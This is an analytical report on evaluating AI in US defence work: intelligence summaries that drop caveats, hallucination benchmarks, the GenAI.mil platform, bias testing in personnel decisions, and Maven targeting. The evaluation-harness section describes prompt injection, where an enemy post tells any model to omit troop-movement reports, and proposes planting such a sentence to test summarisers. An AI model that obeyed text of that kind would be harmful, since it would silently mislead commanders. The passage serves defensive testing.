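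Suppose the brigade at the river has several reports about a ford upstream of the bridge it wants to seize. A model summarises them as "The enemy has moved bridging equipment to the upstream ford and may cross within 48 hours."

| What a summary should preserve | In the source reports | In the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The source and its reliability | One second-hand source with a mixed record | Missing |
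| Observation and inference | Imagery shows covered vehicles, and the source claims they carry bridging equipment | "Bridging equipment", as a fact |
| Likelihood | One agency judges a crossing unlikely (20–45%) | "May cross" |
| Confidence | Low | Missing |
| Disagreement | A second agency judges a crossing likely (55–80%) | Missing |

The summary is seriously misleading even though every phrase in it comes from the reports. Smaller changes of wording matter too. A model that shortens "very likely" to "likely" lowers the estimate from 80–95 per cent to 55–80 per cent.

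According to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined confidence levels, so analysts and agencies use them inconsistently. If two agencies both report "moderate confidence", neither a model nor an officer can reliably determine whether they mean the same thing. The safest summary would keep each agency's wording and attribute it.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

An evaluator begins by splitting the summary into claims small enough to check one at a time. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025), a benchmark of how often language models make things up, uses a language model for this step, which can lose details. In the paper's own example, the original sentence describes the Japanese Empress's flag as having a similar chrysanthemum to another flag, but smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. The three claims derived from it cover the chrysanthemum, the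 background and the shape, but not the smaller size. That omission is harmless, but if the same step dropped "unlikely" from a claim about an enemy attack, the evaluator would be checking something close to the opposite of what the summary said.

The evaluator then checks each claim against the source reports. A claim should count as supported only if the reports state it with the same strength. For example, "The enemy has moved bridging equipment" is unsupported if the reports contain only one source's allegation that it did.

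The evaluator also needs to know what the summary leaves out. Officers who know the mission read the reports and list the key facts, preferably before they see the summary, since a fluent summary could influence what they think is important. The evaluator then counts how many of these facts the summary kept.

If the summary contains 40 claims and the reports support 36 of them, its support rate is 90 per cent. If it includes seven of the ten key facts the officers listed, it has kept 70 per cent of them. Both figures are necessary because a summary consisting of one correct sentence has a support rate of 100 per cent but may keep only one key fact in ten. Neither figure measures whether the summary saves time, since copying out every report would score 100 per cent on both.

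Combining the two figures hides the difference. The usual method, which Bang and colleagues also use, is the harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower figure. Here it is about 79 per cent, and it would be the same for a summary that kept nine key facts out of ten but invented three claims in every ten. Their measure of completeness counts supported claims up to a target of 32 instead of checking for a list of key facts, so a long answer full of correct trivia scores well.

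Testers can learn little about a tool from a single summary, so they need many on different subjects. Even if the claims were independent, finding 36 of 40 supported would be compatible with a true support rate anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent, and finding seven of ten key facts kept would be compatible with a true rate of 40 to 89 per cent. Testers should also test summaries of summaries, because staffs pass reports upwards. If a brigade's model keeps 70 per cent of the key facts and the division's model keeps 70 per cent of those, the division commander receives 49 per cent of the original key facts.

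### When one missing word matters most

Every error counts equally in the percentages. In the 40-claim example, the four unsupported claims might be a misspelt village name, the wrong rank for a colonel, a bridge length overstated by two metres and the wrong date for a convoy that has already passed. One of the three missing facts might be the judgement that an enemy crossing upstream is unlikely.

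Suppose the commander would send the reserve upstream only if a crossing there were more likely than not. An officer who reads "unlikely" puts the chance at 45 per cent at most, so the reserve stays at the bridge. If the summary leaves out that word, the officer reads about the bridging equipment and may well move the reserve to the wrong place. Correcting the other four errors wouldn't have changed the decision. A summary with no unsupported claims and nine of the ten key facts could therefore be worse than one with all ten and four errors.

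An evaluator can ask the officers to mark in advance which key facts could change the decision, then report the loss of any of those separately. The list will never be complete, because some facts only become important later, but this is still better than a single percentage that gives a missing caveat the same weight as a misspelled village name.

Human staffs also lose caveats when they summarise. A fair test would have officers summarise the same reports in the time they normally get, and score their summaries and the model's by the same rules.

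### Invented facts, with and without source documents

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticises the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. As evidence that models are unreliable, it cites the HalluLens finding that "frontier models" make up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would summarise intelligence.

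Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024, on 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. A typical question was who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The models had no documents to consult and answered from what they had learned in training. The worst result came from a small model that was not at the frontier even in 2024.

| Model | Questions it declined | Wrong answers among those attempted | Correct answers among all questions |
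|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 85% | 13% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate, but it declined more than half the questions. GPT-4o answered nearly all of them, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. An intelligence officer might prefer the more cautious model, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Choosing between the models therefore requires knowing how often each one declines to answer, as well as its error rate.

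Bang and colleagues distinguish answers that conflict with a model's training data from answers that conflict with the text supplied to it. Errors in summaries are of the second kind. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates the two, using HalluLens for errors of memory and another dataset, RAGTruth, for errors relative to supplied documents. In RAGTruth, people marked the unsupported passages word by word.

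A summary can misrepresent its source even when what it states is true. In an example from HalluLens, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is where the Games were held but not what the document says. Similarly, a model summarising an intelligence report might replace the report's count of 40 tanks with 31, a number from press coverage in its training data. Even if 31 is correct, the reader will think it came from the report and may treat it as independent confirmation of the press story.

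*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measures something closer to this. Ten models explored databases of company filings, health records and similar material and wrote down what they found. The researchers sampled 1,850 of these findings and counted those that were factually correct but could not be derived from the data. Averaged over three datasets, the rate ranged from 0.61 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69 per cent for Qwen3-Next, with GPT-5.2 at 0.95 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.08. The researchers call the rates very low and say most models had none, although every model's average in their table is above zero.

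These rates are far below those for the short questions, which is encouraging, but a document with many claims could still often contain an error. If the same rates applied to summaries and errors were independent, a 40-claim summary would contain at least one such error about 22 per cent of the time with the best model and about 90 per cent of the time with the worst. The total error rate could be higher, because the count leaves out findings that were simply false.

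*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested summaries of supplied medical documents. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. Unsupported claims were the main failure with all three models, averaging 1.55 on a scale that goes up to three. This average isn't a percentage of wrong claims, so it can't be compared with the other rates. When Williams also gave the models access to a structured database of medical research, the automated faithfulness score rose by 0.013. The gain is statistically significant, as small gains often are in a sample this large, but probably too small for a reader to notice.

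Trial records are also much tidier than intelligence reports, which may contradict one another, come from sources of uneven reliability or contain deliberate deception. A military summariser would need to score well on trial records, but a good score would not be sufficient.

### Machine-produced reports in the agencies

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has gone beyond drafting aids. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in June 2025 that the agency was circulating machine-produced intelligence on a template that marks it as produced without human involvement.

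The label is honest and keeps readers from assuming that an analyst has checked the report. But with no human review before release, the first person able to catch a mistake is the reader, who may not have the imagery. Whitworth's description leaves open whether analysts check a sample afterwards. If they do, automatic release could be reasonable for a narrow product, such as a daily count of ships in a harbour. The label would be more useful if it included a measured error rate, for instance that analysts found 2 per cent of last month's counts wrong.

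Directive 203 already requires every agency to run a programme that evaluates its analytic products against the tradecraft standards, and to report on that programme each year. It makes no exception for products written by software. An agency could therefore include machine-produced reports in the programme and publish their results separately from those for human analysts.

Edwards (2026) reports in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that the Defense Intelligence Agency has begun a 90-day sprint to create an AI platform for its whole workforce. The agency has also adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and other software. These connections let a model draw on more sources, which should reduce omissions, but a reviewer would have to read more to check the result.

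### The evaluation harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asked companies for an evaluation harness under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes a system that would connect to any supplier's model, run it through standard tests, score it and keep monitoring it. The system would have to work on unclassified and classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

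The most valuable requirement is that the harness must let experts compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together on workload, usability and mission performance. As Peck reports in Military Times, DIU wants to know whether human-AI teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The US Air Force trials of machine-written plans did not answer that question. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, also calls for measures of human-AI teams and for the department to run tests itself instead of leaving them to suppliers.

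To test a model's intelligence summaries, one group of officers could get 50 reports and an hour to brief a commander. A second group would get the same reports, the same hour and the model's summary. The model would also produce a briefing alone, and graders who don't know who wrote each briefing would score them all against the key facts.

The harness must also simulate poor or broken communications. A tester could cut off the imagery feed and check whether the summary mentions the gap or reads as though there had been no imagery to report. To test hostile inputs, DIU wants automated attacks with adversarial prompts. These prompts can reach a summariser through the documents it reads. An enemy could write a social media post that tells any model to omit reports of troop movements, and wait for an intelligence staff to collect it. A tester could plant a sentence with the same instruction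 in one of the 50 reports and compare the summaries with and without it.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks must have clear scoring criteria, resist gaming and use open models to set baselines. These requirements are sensible, but the published list doesn't include a catch rate. "Mission performance" could include one if the testers planted errors, or it could mean only that the team finished sooner.

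Companies had until 24 March to respond. According to DIU's *Work With Us*, it often awards contracts within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant an award between late May and late June. No award was publicly known by October 2026, though one could exist in procurement records that the press hasn't covered.

The number of models to test has grown. Kane and Chaudhry write that on 1 May the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most classified networks to eight. If each of the eight released three models a year, testers would have two to evaluate every month. Software can run the AI-only tests at that pace, but tests with human participants would need a steady supply of officers. Kane and Chaudhry complain that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars without naming a responsible office or directing any money to it.

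### The Brazilian protocol for offline models

The Brazilian Air Force study published in September 2026 includes a plan for a later trial with image analysts. The assistant runs on a laptop without a network connection. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds 20 passages in the technical manual, ranks them again more carefully and passes at most five to a language model, which answers with references to the manual.

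| | Harness sought by DIU and ODNI | Protocol from Dantas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Humans alone, AI alone, both together | Analysts by hand, then the same analysts with the assistant |
| Measures | Workload, usability, mission performance | Workload, usability, trust, intention to use |
| Communications | Simulated loss and degradation | The assistant is always offline |
| Hostile inputs | Automated attacks | Not in the protocol |
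| Progress | No award publicly known | Manual part done with four analysts, assisted part still to come |

The Brazilian plan is smaller but closer to a real task, because analysts write a target report. Its main weakness is that it doesn't score the finished report for accuracy. Analysts could find the work easier, and like and trust the assistant, while writing worse reports. They will also have done the task before, so some of any improvement may come from practice. Using a new image and grading the reports would fix much of this.

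In the pilot, the system scored 8 out of 10. One of the four analysts also scored 8 and the other three scored 10, so the abstract's claim that the system "matches the human score" holds for only one analyst. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it also gave justifications, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing. The analysts averaged 26.5 minutes, so requiring justifications removes most of the system's speed advantage.

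If an analyst marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the assistant turns the comment into a rule for later answers. In testing, this made the model use numbered lists after a reviewer asked for them. But a mistaken comment about how to recognise a radar would presumably affect later answers in the same way, so a trial should include some incorrect comments.

### Who checks the summary

An officer can check a summary completely only by reading every report it covers, which takes away the time the summary was meant to save. Suppose the 50 reports take three minutes each to read, or 150 minutes in all, and the summary takes five. An officer who reads only the summary saves 145 minutes but can't tell what it left out.

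Sampling is the compromise that takes the least work. An officer who checks ten of the 40 claims, chosen at random, has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four unsupported ones, but will find only one on average. If only one claim is unsupported, the chance of finding it is 25 per cent. Checking claims also can't reveal an omission. To find one, the officer has to sample the reports, and reading ten of the 50 gives a one-in-five chance of picking the report with the caveat that the summary left out.

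Checking a sample of summaries works better for monitoring a tool than for protecting one decision. A headquarters could fully check one summary in 20. If reading the source reports takes two and a half hours and checking each of 40 claims takes a minute, a full check takes 190 minutes, or about ten minutes per summary produced. The results would show how often the tool invents or omits things, and whether a new version is worse.

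Citations make each claim quicker to check, especially if the link opens the whole passage, because a caveat may be in the next sentence. ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, also calls for source descriptors, which are short notes on the qualities of a source that matter to a judgement. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, these must derive from the source documents, so a model should copy the original descriptor, not write its own. Citations don't help readers notice what a summary omits. They can also encourage automation bias if readers assume that somebody has checked them. The Brazilian assistant got two questions in ten wrong even though it could refer to its manual.

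A second reader who sees only the summary probably adds little, just as a second crew member added little in the cockpit experiments. The second reader would do better to start with the reports, list the key facts and only then open the summary. A second model could do part of this cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. The model that graded short answers for HalluLens was right about 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a second model would misjudge about two of the 40 claims in a summary that has only four errors.

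Whether a full human check is worthwhile depends mostly on how many people will use the summary. If 30 officers read it instead of the reports, they save over 70 hours in total, so a check that takes a little more than three hours is clearly worthwhile. It is therefore hard to justify sending out a widely read report on a complex subject unchecked. When an officer asks for a summary at three in the morning and is its only reader, a full check would take longer than the summary saves. The best use of a few spare minutes is probably to pick the two or three claims on which the decision depends and read the reports behind them in full.

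## GenAI.mil and the use of language models in personnel work

In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its whole workforce desktop access to a commercial language model. By September 2026, more than two million people were using the platform, GenAI.mil, in a single week. Much of what they describe doing with it is paperwork, some of which determines people's careers. The department spent months testing the security of a second company's model before adding it. There is much less public evidence on how accurate the platform's drafts are or how often users correct them.

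### What GenAI.mil offers

GenAI.mil is a website where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models for unclassified work. It opened to three million people on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) described as the first model on the platform. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, a pop-up message announced the site that morning, and several officials feared that someone had hacked their network. In a memo later that day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

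The department announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform, but did not launch it until 31 August, the same day as Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Some earlier reports listed both as already available. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). This one person's impression may be right, but comparing both models on the same tasks would be a better guide.

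Users may enter controlled unclassified information, which *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) defines as sensitive but unclassified government information that needs specific safeguards. Personnel records generally fall into this category. All three companies' models meet Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security standard for cloud services that hold such data. Military Times adds that the security tests involve the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. Such tests cover data leaks and intrusions, so a model can pass them and still get a sergeant's dates of service wrong.

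The Department of War says that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". This probably helps with questions about published regulations, but a web search cannot confirm what a sergeant did last year. BGR also reports that some service members worry about search results contaminating the answers.

Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but office work and operations overlap. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, lists risk assessments that guide operational planning among Gemini's administrative tasks. She also describes a task force that has placed technical experts in the 82nd Airborne Division to build agents into the division's work.

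### Who uses it, and for what

| Date | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, before the launch | 80,000 | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| February 2026 | More than 1 million unique users since launch | MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* |
| April 2026 | More than 1.2 million | Collins |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million "every day" | Michael, in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026) |
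| 31 August 2026 | More than 1.7 million unique users since launch | MeriTalk |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Michael's 1.5 million falls between the running totals for April and August, so he was probably giving the number of people who had ever used the platform, not the number who used it each day. The September figure for one week is higher than the all-time total reported three weeks earlier. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted many new users, or the department may have changed how it counts.

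Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, describes the 80,000 people in the baseline as users of commercial AI tools. If so, the baseline may leave out people who used the military's own chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT, which GenAI.mil is replacing. Some of the 1,775 per cent growth would then come from people switching tools. Adoption has still clearly been fast, but neither the number of users nor an approval rate measures the quality of their work.

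Users told reporters that the platform was good for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages. Others doubted it could do much more, and one defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Users can also build their own agents with little or no programming, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that they had built more than 100,000 by July.

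Some early complaints were about a lack of training. In June, Michael said that 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google and that there was a waiting list. That is about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users he claimed, though others may have trained elsewhere.

### Reports to Congress

Congress required about 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. As an example of what the platform can do, Michael described a user loading the relevant papers and the model drafting one of these reports in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. Jacob Glassman, another senior Pentagon official, described a team that had too few people to write a report it owed Congress. He said he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best, and that about a week later they called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years".

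Glassman did not name the report, so nobody outside the department can compare it with its predecessors. The people who praised it had produced it themselves. Neither story describes anyone checking the draft against its sources, though the teams may well have done so. Rogelberg writes that the quality of the work is still uncertain, and the Pentagon did not respond to her request for comment.

The five hours may or may not include checking. If they don't, and a staff officer needs two minutes to check each of 300 factual claims in a report, checking adds ten hours, for a total of 15 hours instead of 200. If the saving is anywhere near as large as Michael suggests, the department would have ample time to check every report in full.

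Michael calls these reports repetitive, so staff will often give the model last year's report as a template. The most likely error is probably an old figure left in the new draft. It would look right to anyone who remembered last year's version, and congressional staff would be unlikely to notice it because they don't have the source papers. A tester could take an old report and a new set of papers in which 20 figures have changed, then count how many of the old figures remain in the draft and how many of those the staff correct.

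### Personnel tasks in order of consequence

The personnel branch of a staff handles work ranging from answering questions about leave to deciding who will command a battalion. The same chatbot can help with all of it, but the consequences of an error vary greatly with the task.

| Task | What a bad error does | Who might notice | What the test should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a policy question | Someone loses leave or misses a deadline | The person affected, sometimes too late | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
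| Drafting an award or evaluation | A record credits someone with too much or too little | The supervisor and the person described | Accuracy, and consistency when only the name changes |
| Summarising a service record | A board misses an achievement or takes an old problem for a current one | Only someone who reads the full record | Key facts kept, as well as the two measures above |
| Ranking people for promotion or assignment | The wrong person gets the post | Possibly nobody | Validity and group differences, as well as all the measures above |

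The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, moved its GAMECHANGER policy search to GenAI.mil on 26 June 2026, giving the platform a specialised tool for policy questions (CDAO, 2026). Questions about rules that have changed are a good way to test it. For example, service members can normally carry 60 days of leave into a new fiscal year, but a temporary rule during the pandemic allowed some to carry 120. A tool that retrieves the old document will confidently give the wrong answer and cite a real source for it.

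Supervisors who review drafts of awards and evaluations have watched the person work, so they are better placed to catch errors than readers of intelligence summaries, who often know only what the summary contains. But supervisors also want their subordinates to do well, and may leave in flattering claims that the model invented, which a neutral reader would remove. Also, if a model makes every evaluation read equally well, the text no longer helps a selection board tell candidates apart.

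A board that relies on summaries faces the same omission problem as intelligence staffs. An officer's record may contain 20 evaluations from different supervisors, including a poor one from a commander whom the service later removed for misconduct. A summary that mentions the poor evaluation but omits the commander's removal could be accurate in every sentence and would still hurt the officer's chances.

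Ranking differs from other personnel uses of language models because its output is close to a decision. Under federal law, a promotion board can recommend an officer only if a majority of its members agree, and each member swears to act "without prejudice or partiality". These rules keep the formal decision with people, but they don't settle how much software may narrow the field first. Members could still vote on all 1,000 candidates, for example, after carefully reading only the 300 files a tool ranked highest.

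The Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps made GenAI.mil their default platform for generative AI in January 2026, and by February every service except the Coast Guard had adopted it. These decisions also leave open whether supervisors may use it to write evaluations. Neither Michael nor Glassman claims that any board uses it to rank candidates. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, Keith Hardiman, calls AI a "critical force enabler" for human resources. His example is about rationalising software and giving everyone the same data, and he describes AI as an aid to people, "not a replacement".

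### Accuracy, consistency and validity

Testers can check a draft evaluation claim by claim, as they would an intelligence summary. For personnel work, they also need to know whether the model treats two people with the same record alike.

Suppose testers take 200 service records and run each one twice, changing only the first name and pronouns so that the candidate is a man in one version and a woman in the other. The model's recommendation changes in 14 cases. Some of these changes may be random, and running unchanged records twice would show how many to expect. But random changes should favour men and women about equally. If 12 of the 14 favour men, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about once in 77 tests.

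The same method works for other details that shouldn't matter, such as a candidate's home town or the order in which the files arrive. Even with the names deleted, a record might still reveal a candidate's sex or race by mentioning a women's sports team or a historically black college, so testers need to vary those details too.

Validity is harder to measure. A tool is valid if the people it ranks highly perform better later. Agreement with past boards, which a supplier may offer as evidence, shows only that the tool copies the boards, including any mistakes. The agreement rate can also sound more impressive than it is. If boards choose 34 candidates out of 100, a tool that rejects everyone agrees with them 66 per cent of the time.

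A better test would have the tool rank people using their records as they stood ten years ago, then compare the ranking with how they performed afterwards. Even this test would have a serious gap, because nobody knows how the people who were passed over would have done in the higher rank. The measure of later performance also needs to be independent of the tool. If supervisors now write evaluations with GenAI.mil, a model that ranks people from those evaluations may favor some partly because the text matches its own style. Inspection results or removals from command would be more independent, though both depend on more than the individual's ability.

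### When one group is chosen less often

Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 candidates from one group and 28 of 100 from another. The ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.70. Under an American guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign.

The sample is so small that a tool with no tendency to favour either group would still produce a gap of at least 12 points about 7 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.47 to 1.04, so the tool might treat the groups very unequally or equally. If the counts were 400 of 1,000 and 280 of 1,000, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the range would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.79 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

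Even a gap too large to be due to chance doesn't show what caused it. Suppose 50 candidates in the first group and 20 in the second have held a key post, and the tool recommends 60 per cent of those who have held one and 20 per cent of those who haven't.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Held the key post | 30 of 50 chosen (60%) | 12 of 20 chosen (60%) |
| Did not hold it | 10 of 50 chosen (20%) | 16 of 80 chosen (20%) |
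| Total | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The tool treats people with the same experience alike, and the whole gap comes from who held the post. That is a reasonable defence of the tool if the post prepares people for the next rank. If it doesn't, or if supervisors gave it to their favourites, the tool is passing on an earlier unfairness. Someone should also calculate the ratio for boards that work without the tool. If it was 0.70 there too, the tool hasn't widened or narrowed the gap.

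A ratio above 0.80 can be misleading as well. In a promotion that nearly everyone gets, the tool might recommend 96 per cent of one group and 84 per cent of the other. The gap is again 12 points, but the ratio is 0.875, which is above the threshold. Yet the tool would pass over the second group four times as often as the first, and being passed over for an almost automatic promotion damages a career.

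The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, not a definition of discrimination. According to the guidelines, a smaller gap can also matter, and a larger one can be based on too few people to be meaningful. An employer can also defend a method with a low ratio by showing that the method is job-related and necessary.

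The guideline has little legal force in the armed forces. It is used to enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers the Pentagon's civilian employees, but federal appeals courts have generally held that Title VII doesn't cover uniformed personnel. A ratio of 0.70 on an officer promotion board would therefore not violate that law by itself. For civilian jobs, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing claims based only on unequal outcomes. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, but this one makes federal action over a low ratio less likely. The services can still calculate the ratio for their own purposes, which takes almost no effort.

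### The medical red-teaming pilot

The Pentagon has already had staff in military medicine test general-purpose models on the kind of work they do. CDAO ran a red-teaming pilot, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and announced the results in January 2025. According to Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, more than 200 clinical providers and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

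The pilot's main strength was its choice of testers, because a doctor is far more likely than a software engineer to notice that a summary has left out a crucial drug. The exercise was also meant to produce data that others could use to test later models.

The number 800 is hard to interpret, however. It comes to about four findings per participant, which would be roughly 8 per cent of requests if each participant tried 50, or 40 per cent if each tried ten. The findings were "potential" faults, and the total counts a clumsy phrase the same as a dangerous dose. Red-teamers also look for trouble, so their findings show what can go wrong rather than how often it does in normal use. And because they expect faults, their results can't show how often a tired doctor who expects the summary to be right would catch an error.

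Personnel staff could use almost the same format, because the two medical tasks closely resemble summarising a service record and answering a policy question. Two hundred personnel clerks and supervisors could spend a few days trying to make the models fail on real problems from their offices. The testers could then plant the worst errors in an ordinary day's work and count how many of these errors other staff catch.

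### How much testing office work needs

At the Hudson Institute, Michael compared the risks of GenAI.mil to those of a web browser. Staff can misuse a browser, so the department has policies against misuse, and he thought AI was "not that different". He was talking about the average employee, not troops in combat.

Most office uses of language models don't need a test with planted errors and hundreds of officers, because a bad memo is usually easy to spot and fix. If the department demanded a long evaluation before staff could draft a slide with a language model, some would probably paste the material into a chatbot on their own phones, where it would be less secure.

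Unlike a browser, which displays pages that other people wrote, a language model writes text that the user then signs. The number of users also matters. Suppose two million people make ten requests a week, one answer in 100 contains a significant error, and users catch nine errors in ten. About 20,000 errors a week would get through, or roughly a million a year. Most would have trivial consequences, and staff working by hand make plenty of mistakes too. But a shared model may make the same mistake in every office, whereas human mistakes vary from one office to the next.

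This matters most for personnel work, where small effects can add up unnoticed. Suppose 40 per cent of candidates pass each promotion board, and a model's wording makes one group's evaluations look weaker by a tenth of a standard deviation. About 36 per cent of that group would pass. The ratio between the two pass rates would be 0.90, well above four-fifths, and no single reader would see anything wrong with an evaluation. After three such promotions, about 470 of every 10,000 people in the affected group would have reached the top rank, against about 640 of every 10,000 other candidates, a ratio of 0.74, which is below four-fifths.

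Because so many people use the platform, small errors can do a lot of harm, but a single test can benefit every user. One person could grade a test of 500 policy questions in about 42 hours, at five minutes per question. The department can't do the same for 100,000 custom agents, since even one hour on each would take about 50 people a full year. It would first need to know which agents handle evaluations, records or rankings. GAO's review included 378 use cases, which suggests that the department's inventory isn't detailed enough to identify those agents.

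Owen Daniels of CSET, quoted by Oliverio, wants service members to learn to recognise when it is inappropriate to delegate a decision to a machine. That is harder on a platform where they use the same chat window to write a slide and to rank ten captains. The department could require anyone who builds an agent to declare whether it will help to judge people, and keep any agent that will do so switched off until someone has run the name-swapping test. Testing 200 records twice each would need only 400 requests.

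## Maven Smart System, from Army exercises to the Iran war

US forces use GenAI.mil for office work and Maven Smart System to find and strike targets. In February 2026, Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, and one of the buildings they hit that day was a school. The Pentagon says people make the final decision on every strike. No published figure shows how often the system or its users pick the wrong target.

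### From a detection to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. Maven Smart System grew out of the project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the platform works from public demonstrations, company documents and press reports. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Army's version. The table combines the two accounts.

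| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and unit positions on one map | No approval needed |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around each possible target in an image | An analyst checks the label |
| Select | Organises possible targets and helps to rank them | Staff choose targets and rule out unlawful ones |
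| Match | Ranks aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer picks one |
| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Order | Passes the order to the unit | A user orders the strike |
| Assess | Shows live images of the result and stores damage reports | Analysts judge what the strike did |

The commander in the loop approves a target that other people selected, possibly from a list that software ranked, so much depends on the earlier checks. An analyst can check a yellow box by comparing it with the picture underneath. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Such conclusions are harder to check because an analyst can't compare them with a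 single picture.

Some targets start as entries in databases of known military sites rather than as yellow boxes, and those entries may be years old. Neither account describes a step where the software requires someone to confirm that such an entry is still correct.

### The Army exercises

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 with a narrow aim. Brigadier General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk, said the Corps wanted software to find possible targets in wide-area surveillance and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the first test, that August, "did not go especially well". Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the Corps, said the test had shown "the art of the possible".

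Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles and tried each version in an exercise. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them. A separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing.

Probasco found some evidence that soldiers were paying attention. When the weather changed and image recognition got worse, they had the developers adjust it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These are good examples of human oversight, but they don't show what share of problems operators caught, because they include only the problems that somebody noticed.

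In 2024 the Corps's leaders still had reservations about the system. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Cogbill, then deputy commander, gave it a "C". The exercises have continued, and *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes one in December 2025 in which troops shared targeting data through Maven while testing drones and counter-drone defences.

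### Where "20 people instead of 2,000" comes from

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco's August 2024 paper. She writes that the Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's American time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. That cell handled targets that might move or disappear before the normal planning cycle could reach them.

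Her team interviewed members of the Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The paper covers how the Army and its suppliers built the system, and deliberately omits the details of how it works. It doesn't explain how anyone measured "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. Later accounts disagree on the date of the result, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put in 2022 and CSIS links to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

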